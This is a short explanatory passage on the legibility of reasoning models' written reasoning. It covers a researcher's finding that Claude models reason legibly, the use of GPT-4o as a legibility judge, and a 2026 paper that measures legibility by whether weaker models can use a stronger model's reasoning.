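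The Claude models' legible reasoning suggests that legibility need not reduce performance much. But Jose notes that these models gained less from written reasoning than the others did, perhaps because they had less reinforcement learning of this kind.

Legibility is also hard to measure. Jose used GPT-4o as the judge and later heard that it had rated some difficult but readable reasoning as too illegible. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, from 2026, instead judges legibility by whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. If an odd passage helps a weaker model reach the right answer, it probably contains more than leftover words. If it doesn't help, the passage may be meaningless, or the weaker model may be unable to follow it.
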